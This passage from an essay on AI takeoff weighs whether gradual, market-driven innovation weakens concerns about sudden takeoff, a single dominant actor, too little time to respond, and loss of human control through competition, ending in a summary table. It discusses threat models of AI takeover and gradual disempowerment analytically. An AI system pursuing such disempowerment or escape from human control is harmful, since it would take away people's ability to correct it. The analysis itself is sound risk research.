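Markets also eliminate less efficient companies more slowly than simple models predict. In 2011 Yudkowsky discussed an analysis in which a company whose simulated workers ran 10% faster than anyone else's would soon control the whole market, but he conceded that this probably wouldn't happen in practice. He recalled a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others, yet the less efficient ones still took ten years to go out of business. This delay makes it harder for one company to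 take over quickly and would give people years to respond to gradual disempowerment.

People might still fail to respond to a slow takeoff. The owners of fishing boats can watch a fish stock shrink for decades, but an owner who stays in port alone loses money and hardly helps the fish. A slow process gives people time to reach an agreement, but it doesn't give any one of them a reason to act before the others do.

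TJ's view of markets strengthens this concern. TJ valued markets because they produce good designs that nobody could have planned. Markets have served people fairly well because people did most of the work and nearly all of the buying, so most companies had to satisfy them to succeed. If AI systems did more of the work and made more of the purchases, markets might be just as inventive while selecting for things people don't want. The more selection can achieve without foresight, the further it could go in that direction before anyone understood what was happening.

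### Time to respond

The objection suggests that people would have more warning than in a sudden takeoff. Ord thinks recursive self-improvement would probably speed up AI capabilities more than it would speed up safety research or society's ability to respond. He also fears that the jumps in capability between models would be too large for society to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful AI. If improvements depend on many slow trials, these jumps should be smaller.

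People learn to make technology safe largely through trial and error. Investigators study a plane crash, engineers correct the fault, and later aircraft are safer. If foresight contributes as little to innovation as TJ thought, it may contribute little to safety as well, and lawmakers will struggle to prevent problems they haven't seen. They also can't use trial and error on a mistake that leaves people unable to correct it. A slower takeoff would give people more time to respond, but they would need more time because of these problems.

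The table shows how each concern changes if the objection is right about innovation in general.

| Concern | Effect of the objection | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sudden takeoff | Weakens it somewhat | Progress that waits for factories, customers or slow experiments can't explode within weeks. But AI researchers run most of their trials on computers, so a sudden takeoff remains possible unless computing power or something else holds them back. |
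| One dominant actor | Weakens it somewhat | Many small innovations are hard for one group to find alone and hard to keep secret. But expensive trials limit the number of competitors, and faster progress makes any lead worth more. |
| Too little time to respond | Leaves it largely unchanged | Gradual progress gives people more time, but they would also have to develop laws and safety methods by trial and error. Companies can hide progress by keeping their best models for internal use. |
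| Loss of control through competition | Strengthens it | If markets can produce powerful results that nobody planned, they can also produce harmful ones. This requires no intelligence explosion, and it makes careful selection by people a less reliable safeguard. |
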